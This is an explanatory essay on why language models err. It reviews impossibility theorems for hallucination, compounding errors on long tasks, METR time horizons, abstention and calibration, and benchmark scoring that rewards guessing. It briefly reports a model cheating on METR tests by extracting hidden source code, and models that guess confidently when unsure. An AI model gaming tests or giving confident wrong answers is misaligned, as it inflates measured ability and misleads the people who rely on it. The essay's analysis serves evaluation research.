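Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as knowledge bases, programmed restrictions or human control. They call this a direct corollary of the theorem. But whether a system is safe enough for a job depends on how often it fails and how much harm those failures cause, and the theorem doesn't establish either. The advice may still be good, but it needs other evidence.

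They say the theorem doesn't cover models with such aids, because the aids supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. But a model combined with a calculator and an unchanging database is still one program, so someone could put the combination on the list and construct a truth that it gets wrong. The exemption holds only if the model has a source that is right about whatever the truth turns out to be.

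Every program fails on some questions, even when nobody constructed the correct answers to make it fail. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues prove that any model that always answers yes or no must get infinitely many of these questions wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, adding a table of corrections for those cases would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

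Mohsin and colleagues consider this practically relevant because users ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. However, a programmer normally asks about one particular loop, often a short one, and the theorem is compatible with a model that answers correctly for every loop people actually ask about.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves in its main theorem that when all the parts of a model that hold a relevant fact compete to contribute it to the answer, the combined answer can carry more confidence than the parts justify. That answer may still be true. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and Karpowicz states that it does not prove that every model or every query must fail.

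### Infinitely many failures can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that the failing questions are infinite in number. They even strengthen the result by constructing one truth on which every possible model fails infinitely often. (No program can compute that truth, since such a program would itself be a model that never failed.) But they argue that the number of failing questions is the wrong thing to measure. They look instead at

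*failure probability = P(the model's answer to S is unacceptable)*

where S is a question drawn at random, according to how often each question comes up in use.

Suppose a system is right on every input up to some length L and wrong on every longer one. Inputs have no maximum length, so the system fails on infinitely many of them. But if only one in a million of the inputs it receives is longer than L, it errs once in a million uses on average.

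In a simple pattern adapted from Suzuki and colleagues, half of all inputs have length 1, a quarter have length 2, an eighth have length 3, and so on. The share longer than L is then (1/2)^L, which is just under one in a million when L is 20. If the developer raises L to 30, the share falls to just under one in a billion, though the number of failing inputs is still infinite.

Their main theorem is that, for any truth and any pattern of use, a suitable training method can almost certainly bring the failure probability below any chosen target, given enough data. The training questions must follow the same distribution as the questions in use, and the training answers must be acceptable. Some amount of data is enough even if developers don't know how quickly long inputs become rare, but they need to know this to calculate the amount in advance.

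The proof uses a program that memorizes each training question with its answer and returns a blank for everything else. This works because there are only finitely many short questions, so a large enough collection will include nearly all the short ones people ask, and long questions are too rare to matter. But the collection may need to be enormous, since a 26-letter alphabet gives about 2 × 10^28 strings of length 20 alone.

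Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend memorization in practice. They also prove that in the worst case any method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with length, unless it can exploit some regularity in language or in the truth. Their theorem shows that infinitely many failures don't imply a high failure rate, but it gives no reason to believe that any existing model has a low one.

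They conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the data or the algorithm is at fault. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because their "algorithm" includes limits on computation, which more training may not remove.

A small probability of hallucination is not necessarily negligible. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucinations to errors in data compression, where engineers routinely ignore sequences that almost never occur. They accept that the comparison may not suit every field. A wrong dose of a drug is more serious than a corrupted file, and with an error rate of one in a million, a service used a billion times a day would make a thousand errors a day.

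### When the questions change

The reply also depends on people continuing to ask the same kinds of question. Suppose users like the system with L = 20 and start sending it longer inputs. Previously, half of the inputs that reached any given length went on to the next, and the average length was 2. If nine in ten now go on, the average rises to 10 and the share longer than 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The failure rate has risen from one in a million to about one in eight, although the system has not changed.

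A better system could also seem no more reliable than the old one. If a new model doubles L and users respond by doubling the length of their inputs, they will see failures as often as before. A developer who tested the new model only on last year's inputs would record an improvement that users don't experience.

There is some reason to expect users to delegate harder work as models improve. Few people would have given GPT-3.5 a 14-day programming project like Healey's Sokoban solver. But a firm that uses a model to sort invoices may send it much the same work every year. Companies with usage records could check by estimating how long a skilled person would need for each request and comparing the results from year to year. They would have to follow the same users over time, because newcomers with simple requests could lower the average even as experienced users delegated harder work.

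In the invented example, the developer could prevent every failure by blocking inputs longer than 20. Length is a much worse guide to real failures. The car-wash question, for example, is only a sentence or two long.

Adversaries are a bigger problem, because a failure that is rare among ordinary users can become common once someone looks for it. An attacker who finds one question the system fails on can send it repeatedly and get a failure rate close to 100%, regardless of the rate for the average user.

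Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove that an attacker with a copy of the program doesn't even need to search. If a system always answers, anyone who has its program can write down arithmetic questions that it gets wrong. To produce *N* such questions, each needs to be no longer than

*length of the program + 3,300 + log N*

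when the programming language is MATLAB. A trillion failing questions therefore need to be only about 12 characters longer than a single one.

These questions need only basic arithmetic, but their wording can be complicated. In one example from Bastounis and colleagues, a patient has two treatments that deliver a drug at different rates, and the task is to reach a total dose as quickly as possible. The answer is to use only the faster treatment. Bastounis and colleagues show that some system can solve every problem of this kind if each problem comes in one agreed wording. But a question may also give a rate as a computer program that calculates its digits, and infinitely many programs describe the same number. A system that accepts all these wordings and always answers must fail on infinitely many questions.

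This threat is weaker than it first appears. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so a question as long as its program would be extremely long. According to Bastounis and colleagues, shorter failing questions also exist, but a wrong answer to a contrived sum rarely hurts anyone. An attacker would probably do better exploiting ordinary weaknesses, such as models' susceptibility to misleading details, which leads them to recommend walking to a car wash.

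Fixing each failure as it turns up doesn't stop a determined adversary. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is mainly about whether a system can be both accurate and trusted, but it also considers a developer who retrains a system to solve a question it failed. The same construction then produces a new question that the retrained system can't solve. The paper stresses that this is a worst case and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Repairs can also make attacks slower and more expensive, which is often all that security measures achieve.

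### The same argument applied to people

Turing discussed these limits because critics used them to argue that machines must be inferior to human minds. He replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. He added that a wrong answer shows a person's superiority only over that one machine, and another machine might have answered correctly.

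The informal argument applies to people almost unchanged. A person has limited memory and a limited lifespan, and a hospital or a court has limited staff, records and time, so there are questions about arbitrary facts that each will get wrong or leave unanswered. The diagonal proof applies less clearly, because it covers only what a program can compute, and philosophers disagree about whether human thought is computable. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* describes problems that people can solve and an accurate, trusted system can't, but people who can solve those problems can still be wrong about others.

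An employer who rejected an AI system because it must fail on some question would have to reject every human applicant for the same reason. Hospitals judge surgeons by how often their operations go wrong and how serious the consequences are, without requiring proof that they will never make a mistake. They can judge an AI system the same way. Even if the error rates are equal, the surgeon may still be the better choice. Surgeons have different training and tend to make different mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same weak spots, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

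## What happens as tasks get longer and harder

Some questions are hard only because answering them takes a lot of work. A program could answer them correctly but might need more time than anyone will give it. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that a computer allowed more steps can solve problems that no program, however well designed, can solve in fewer.

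The theorem counts steps relative to the length of the input, *n*. Suppose one limit allows about n² steps and another about n³, which for an input of 1,000 symbols means a million steps and a billion. Then there is some yes-or-no problem that a program can solve correctly on every input within the larger limit, while every program that stays within the smaller limit fails on some input. The proof uses the diagonal method to construct this problem, so it is artificial. Showing that a useful task needs a long time is much harder. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that there are virtually no proofs that a specific problem needs more time than it takes to read the input.

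### The work in a single pass

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies the theorem to language models. Most language models use a *transformer*, a network design that compares every token of its input with the others. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each as a list of d numbers, one pass through the network takes about N² × d operations, however hard the question is. If a calculation needs more operations than the model performs, the model can get the right answer only by chance.

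Their theorem is that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or more, with n smaller than N. They extend this to *agents*, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and add that agents can't reliably check each other's work on such tasks. In their example, an agent checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest would have to compare it with about 10^17 others if it tried them all.

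A single pass involves a fixed amount of work for a prompt of a given length. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt is about renewable energy or an equation. Their formula, N² × d, gives less than 900,000 when N, the number of tokens, is 17 and d is 3,072, as it is for that model. The measured count is about 120,000 times larger because most of the work on a short prompt comes from multiplying the numbers that represent each token by the model's weights. Sikka and Sikka leave this work out because they expect N to be much larger than d.

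Their matrix example also fails under their own formula. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both grids, so N is at least 2n², and the budget N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d, which exceeds n³ for every grid. Two 100-by-100 grids need a million multiplications, while the formula allows more than a trillion operations. Volker Strassen published a faster method than the schoolbook one in 1969.

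The general theorem has the same problem. Because n is smaller than N, n³ is smaller than N² × n, so the budget is large enough whenever n is no greater than d, which is in the thousands for many models. A model with enough operations may still not have learned how to multiply matrices, but the counting argument can't show that it must fail.

The argument is stronger when a short prompt requires an enormous calculation. "List every sequence of 50 zeros and ones" is only a few tokens long, but the answer has about 10^15 lines. No model could write it out. A conventional program printing a million lines a second would also need about 36 years, so this is hardly a weakness specific to language models.

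### Why written steps matter

A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced. *Chain of thought*, the practice of writing intermediate steps before the answer, therefore lets a model do more work on a harder question. Sikka and Sikka's single-pass budget doesn't include this extra work.

Without such steps, transformers have real weaknesses. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering means looking up one fact and using it to look up another. They prove that a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, must sometimes get this wrong when

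*n log n > H(d + 1)p*

where *n* is the number of people, *H* is the number of comparisons the layer makes in parallel, *d* is how many numbers each comparison produces, and *p* is the number of bits in each number. With 32 comparisons of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, the limit is about 5,300 people. Real models have dozens of layers, and the theorem covers only one. A model can also write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen, although Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs many more written tokens when the chain of lookups is long.

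*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found a similar effect in experiments. One task was to work out the result of a series of shuffles of five objects. Transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps can grow only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little. If it can grow in proportion to the input length, the transformer can follow any process that moves between a fixed set of states, such as tracking which of five positions an object is in. A suitable transformer can imitate *t* steps of a simple computer by writing about *t* tokens. If the number of steps can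 grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve when their number of steps is limited in the same way.

These results are about idealized transformers with the best possible settings, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many passes would probably take too much compute. But the results do show that the limits on what a model can do in one pass don't apply to what it can do in many.

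Sikka and Sikka considered this objection and don't believe that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 escape the limit. One of their reasons is that a model can still do only a limited amount of work in each pass, and a single step may need more. That is a reason to write smaller steps. People do long division on paper one digit at a time, which lets them divide numbers too large to divide in their heads.

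Their other, much stronger reason is that models have a limited number of tokens for reasoning, and many tasks need more. Tomlinson and colleagues studied three simple tasks, including deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros. They prove that if each step can use only a fixed amount of information from the input, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. When they tested GPT-5.2, the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to input length, and models did substantially worse when the researchers limited the models' reasoning too tightly.

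*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a version of the time hierarchy theorem for the steps a transformer writes out. For an input of length n, a transformer allowed about n^1.01 steps can solve some problem that no transformer can solve in about n steps, and the same holds for larger step budgets. Earlier results only separated budgets much further apart, such as n and n⁹. Le and colleagues separate closer budgets by adding filler symbols to the input, which changes the number of steps allowed relative to the input's length.

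Any fixed total budget is too small for some tasks, but it may still be enough for booking a flight or filing a tax return.

### Agents that can run programs

An agent can also write a program and run it, and the program's steps don't count towards the model's budget. Multiplying matrices takes a few lines of code. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route through the 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, without trying every possible route, and a laptop can run it in seconds. Many other answers, such as a finished sudoku, are much easier to check than to find.

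*Hallucination Stations* received little attention until Wired covered it in January 2026. Landymore noted in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that it had not been peer-reviewed. Wired reported that the start-up Harmonic checks its models' output with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, Amit Zavery, an executive at the software company ServiceNow, replied that his company's agents rely less on a language model than the ones in the paper and that the paper's conclusions don't apply to them.

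These replies contradict the paper less than they seem to. Sikka and Sikka write that their limits apply to individual models, that several models together can do more, and that other researchers are building composite systems to get around the limits. Since most agents are composite systems, the paper's claim about agents is much weaker than its theorem suggests. But ServiceNow is defending its own product, and customers can't infer how often that product fails from the fact that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

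### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

As further support, Sikka and Sikka cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for *n* disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

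Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved short versions of puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help much. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving skills.

Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The models had to write out every move, and 15 disks require 32,767 moves, more than fit in the permitted output. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one. He also pointed out that the Apple team had given models a zero on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

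Lawsen's point about river crossing is plainly right, and those results should not count. The output limit explains less. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which would fit within the limit, but the models were already failing at about that size. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone who only needs the moves can ask for a program, but an agent that has to deal with a thousand customer records individually can't always replace the work with a short program.

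A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as tasks get longer, even if the way it reasons doesn't change, because small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. At 99% per step, it would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time. With the same 99.9% accuracy on every move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks (127 moves), 36% of the time with ten (1,023 moves) and less than 2% of the time with twelve (4,095 moves).

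Compounding can't account for everything the Apple team found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The researchers suggested that the river puzzle is rarer in training text, which would be another example of the frequency effect that McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers.

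### A million steps without an error

Because errors compound, one remedy may be to make each step more reliable. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system of language models had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that doesn't write long reasoning.

The system split the task into single moves and prompted the model for one at a time, giving it the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. It repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers from the model that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that its reasoning had gone wrong.

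Voting works because the chance of a wrong answer winning shrinks very quickly. If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance that the right one first gains a lead of *k* votes is

*p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)*

Suppose the model chooses the right move 99.8% of the time (an invented figure). Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by three votes before it is made, the chance of a wrong move falls to about eight in a billion, and the system completes the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. This takes at least three requests per move, or more than three million for the puzzle.

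The result depended on unusually favourable conditions. The prompt included a method already known to work. The puzzle splits into tiny steps, and a short description of the disks contains everything the model needs for the next one. Votes are easy to count because two answers either match exactly or don't. Voting on a paragraph of legal advice would be much harder.

Voting also helps only if the model is usually right and its mistakes vary between attempts. GPT-5.2 failed the car-wash question every time, so a vote across repeated attempts would still have chosen the wrong answer, walking. The million-step run shows that length alone doesn't make failure inevitable, but it gives little reason to expect the same reliability on work that nobody knows how to divide into steps.

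### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how models' success rates change with task length. Its tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and uses their times to measure length. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

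Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on an older version of METR's tests, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be

*289 minutes × log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes*

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. METR reads both horizons off this curve, and those two values are enough to reconstruct it and compare it with a constant rate of failure.

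| Human time for the task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The fitted curve is lower for short tasks and higher for long ones, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. The model would then fail some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones.

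More direct evidence comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With the six runs per task that METR now uses, a model with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. GPT-5's failures therefore depended heavily on the task, and rerunning a failed task often would not have helped.

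The exact gap between the two horizons is less reliable, because errors in the human times would also flatten the curve by mixing easy and hard tasks. Some of those times are estimates. In its January update of the test suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Higher standards of reliability are even harder to measure. For Opus 4.5, the fitted curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, whereas a constant failure rate would put it at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Someone who needs a model to be right 99% of the time can't get that assurance from a horizon of several hours.

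Horizons can grow even though errors compound, partly because agents can correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps, catching nine out of ten of them in time raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

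### The newest measurements

By 2026 METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. A long time horizon can therefore partly reflect skill at passing tests that doesn't help users get work done.

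METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, models would still fail half their attempts at tasks of that length.

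Models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons seem to be far shorter in real workplaces than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks in METR's tests.

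METR never claimed that its tasks were typical of real work, though Naam concludes that the charts are wrong about the real world. On its page, METR calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real work, because the instructions are complete and a program can score the result. METR also uses times from people who are new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project might take a tenth as long. Sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time could therefore correspond to well over an hour on METR's scale, which would explain much of the gap, though not all of it.

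OpenAI's researchers may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the agents' success rates. Even so, the rates have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

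Doubling the length of a task lowered agents' success rate by about eleven percentage points in October. The kind of task made a much larger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% of the time at launching it and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The comparison is rough because some of these tasks may also be longer than others. But a manager at OpenAI who knew only how long a job would take a person could not reliably predict whether an agent could do it.

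## Systems that can decline to answer

A manager who can't predict which jobs an agent will fail at could still use it safely if the agent turned those jobs down. A system should be judged by how many questions it can answer while keeping its error rate below a given limit, because a system that declines everything makes no errors but is useless.

### How declining lowers the error rate

*Abstention* means declining to answer, such as by replying "I don't know". *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers when it may abstain. A common design gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score below a threshold. The threshold is easiest to choose if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

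Suppose a calibrated model is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence is 99% on 400 of them, 90% on 300, 70% on 200 and 40% on the last 100.

| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 154 | 15.4% | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 94 | 10.4% | 40 |
| 90% | 70% | 34 | 4.9% | 180 |
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 450 |

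Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% prevents 30 errors but withholds another 270 right answers. This is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

Calibration alone doesn't let a confidence threshold separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported 84.6% confidence on all 1,000 questions would be perfectly calibrated, because 846 of its answers are right, but any threshold would accept all of its answers or none. A model that overstates its confidence can be more useful, as long as it reports higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because the developer can raise the threshold to compensate.

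Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe named subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time, which suggests they had learned about the same amount. But Gemma gave false descriptions for 58.7% of the questions and Llama for only 30%, because Llama declined far more often. Some models declined so often that they became much less useful. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions.

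### A problem that a trusted system must decline

Even an ideal system would have to decline some problems that people can solve. Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California prove this in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, using strict definitions of three properties:

- *Accurate*: the system answers every problem correctly or declines it. If its answers involve some randomness, even the rarest of them must be right.
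- *Trusted*: a group of people assume that the system is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- *Human-level*: whenever a person can prove the solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three. The proof concerns a system, A, that reads a program and judges whether the program finishes on every input. The system may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know".

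Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, G, to defeat A. Its input consists of a program P and a record T, which is supposed to show every step A took when it judged P. G works as follows:

1. Check that each step in T is one that A could really take when judging P. If not, stop.
2. Check that T ends with the verdict that P always finishes. If not, stop.
3. Check that P accepts this kind of input. If not, stop.
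4. Run P on the same input, P and T, and output something different from what P outputs.

If A is accurate, G always finishes. The first three steps are short checks, so only the fourth could run forever. But G reaches the fourth step only if A has judged that P always finishes, and if A is accurate, P does always finish.

However, A can never give that verdict about G itself. Suppose it did, and someone gave G its own program together with the record of A's verdict. All three checks would succeed, so G would run itself on the same input and then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. G would instead keep calling itself without end, and A's verdict would be false. A can't answer that G fails to finish either, since G does in fact finish, so an accurate A has to decline to answer.

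People who trust A to be accurate can solve the problem by using the argument above to prove that G always finishes. A can't use the same argument to reach that verdict, because giving the verdict would make it false.

The people's advantage thus comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on testing as well as on proof, but a million successes don't prove that A never errs. Their definitions also limit A to three replies. If it could answer "G always finishes, provided that A is accurate", it would do as well as the people who trust it.

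A similar result holds for systems with a time limit. The program queries A about whether the program itself will still be running after T steps, and stops as soon as A answers yes. A quick yes would be false, because the program would then stop before T steps. An accurate A must therefore decline to answer unless it has nearly T steps to run. However large T is, people who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't finish within T steps.

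Looser definitions would let a system have all three properties. If "accurate" meant wrong once in a billion ordinary uses, a mistake about G would hardly count against the system. If "human-level" meant matching people on the work they actually do, declining G wouldn't count against it either. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that these looser versions could be valuable in practice.

They also show that it doesn't help to let the system answer with a probability that a program will finish, even if that answer only has to be within 0.25 of the true probability. If such a system always finishes its own work, there is still a program it must decline even though that program provably finishes at least 99% of the time. But this accuracy requirement applies to every program separately. The theorem doesn't rule out ordinary calibration, which is averaged over many answers and would barely be affected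 by a few bad errors on contrived programs.

### Giving up when time runs out

Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that a trustworthy system must be able to reply "I don't know". Their *consistent reasoning paradox* is that a system that always answers and, like people, accepts a problem in any wording makes errors that a narrower system avoids. In their example of two drug treatments, the errors arise when a rate can be given as a program that prints its digits.

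The problem is roughly like comparing two numbers digit by digit. If both programs print 0.5000 and keep going, a difference may appear at the thousandth digit or never. A system that always answers must commit to an answer at some point, and the digits may differ right after that. Studying the programs' code often helps, but the theorem shows that no method works in every case.

A system that may decline to answer can avoid these errors entirely. Bastounis and colleagues prove that such a system can work for a set number of minutes and then either give a correct answer with a proof or reply "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer. It always declines when a problem has several right answers, as happens when the two rates are equal.

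Giving the system more time therefore lets it answer more problems without adding errors. But no program can calculate in advance how long is enough for every problem, so the system has to stop at some point with no way to tell whether another minute would have produced an answer.

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that a system of this kind "cannot be 'almost sure'". They prove that if a checker that uses random choices is right more than half the time on each question in a collection, someone can turn it into one that is always right on that collection. Since no perfect checker exists for all these problems, no checker can be 95% reliable on each of them. The theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about 95% of the questions users send, which most buyers would find useful.

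### Why language models guess

Language models also give false answers about ordinary facts, even when they could decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such answers to two stages of training.

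In the first stage, a model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if someone accepts the statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain cutoff and rejects the rest. They prove that

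*share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ*

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly write. For birthdays, V/E is under 1%, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it gets about half the test wrong, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes are false.

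A model can infer many facts from patterns, but not a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate for such facts from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower this minimum to about 19% for a billion training examples when δ is zero.

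Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data missed. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this. If a fifth of the items in a large sample turned up only once, the next item has about a one-in-five chance of being new. When the items are people's birthdays, the training text contains no information about the new ones. A model that imitates confident text will supply a date anyway, and that date will almost always be wrong.

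This result covers only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the diagonal proof, which counts every output other than the true answer, including "I don't know", as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that accuracy will never reach 100% but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." The argument assumes that a model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

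In the second stage, developers could train models to decline, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Training models to do well on such tests is likely to produce models that guess.

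The explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't train two models under different scoring rules to see which guessed more. They reprint one suggestive result from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, but they matched less closely afterwards.

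### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

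*p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3*

Answering gains points on average only when *p* is above 75%. At 80% confidence, it gains an average of 0.2 points, and at 60% it loses 0.6.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The same formula can set a threshold for real use. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to reflect real harms, which depend on the application and its users. Stating the threshold at least lets one model adapt to different thresholds, and testers can check whether it makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

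The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. A model that assigns 97% confidence to a wrong answer will give that answer at any of these thresholds.

### How often current models decline when they should

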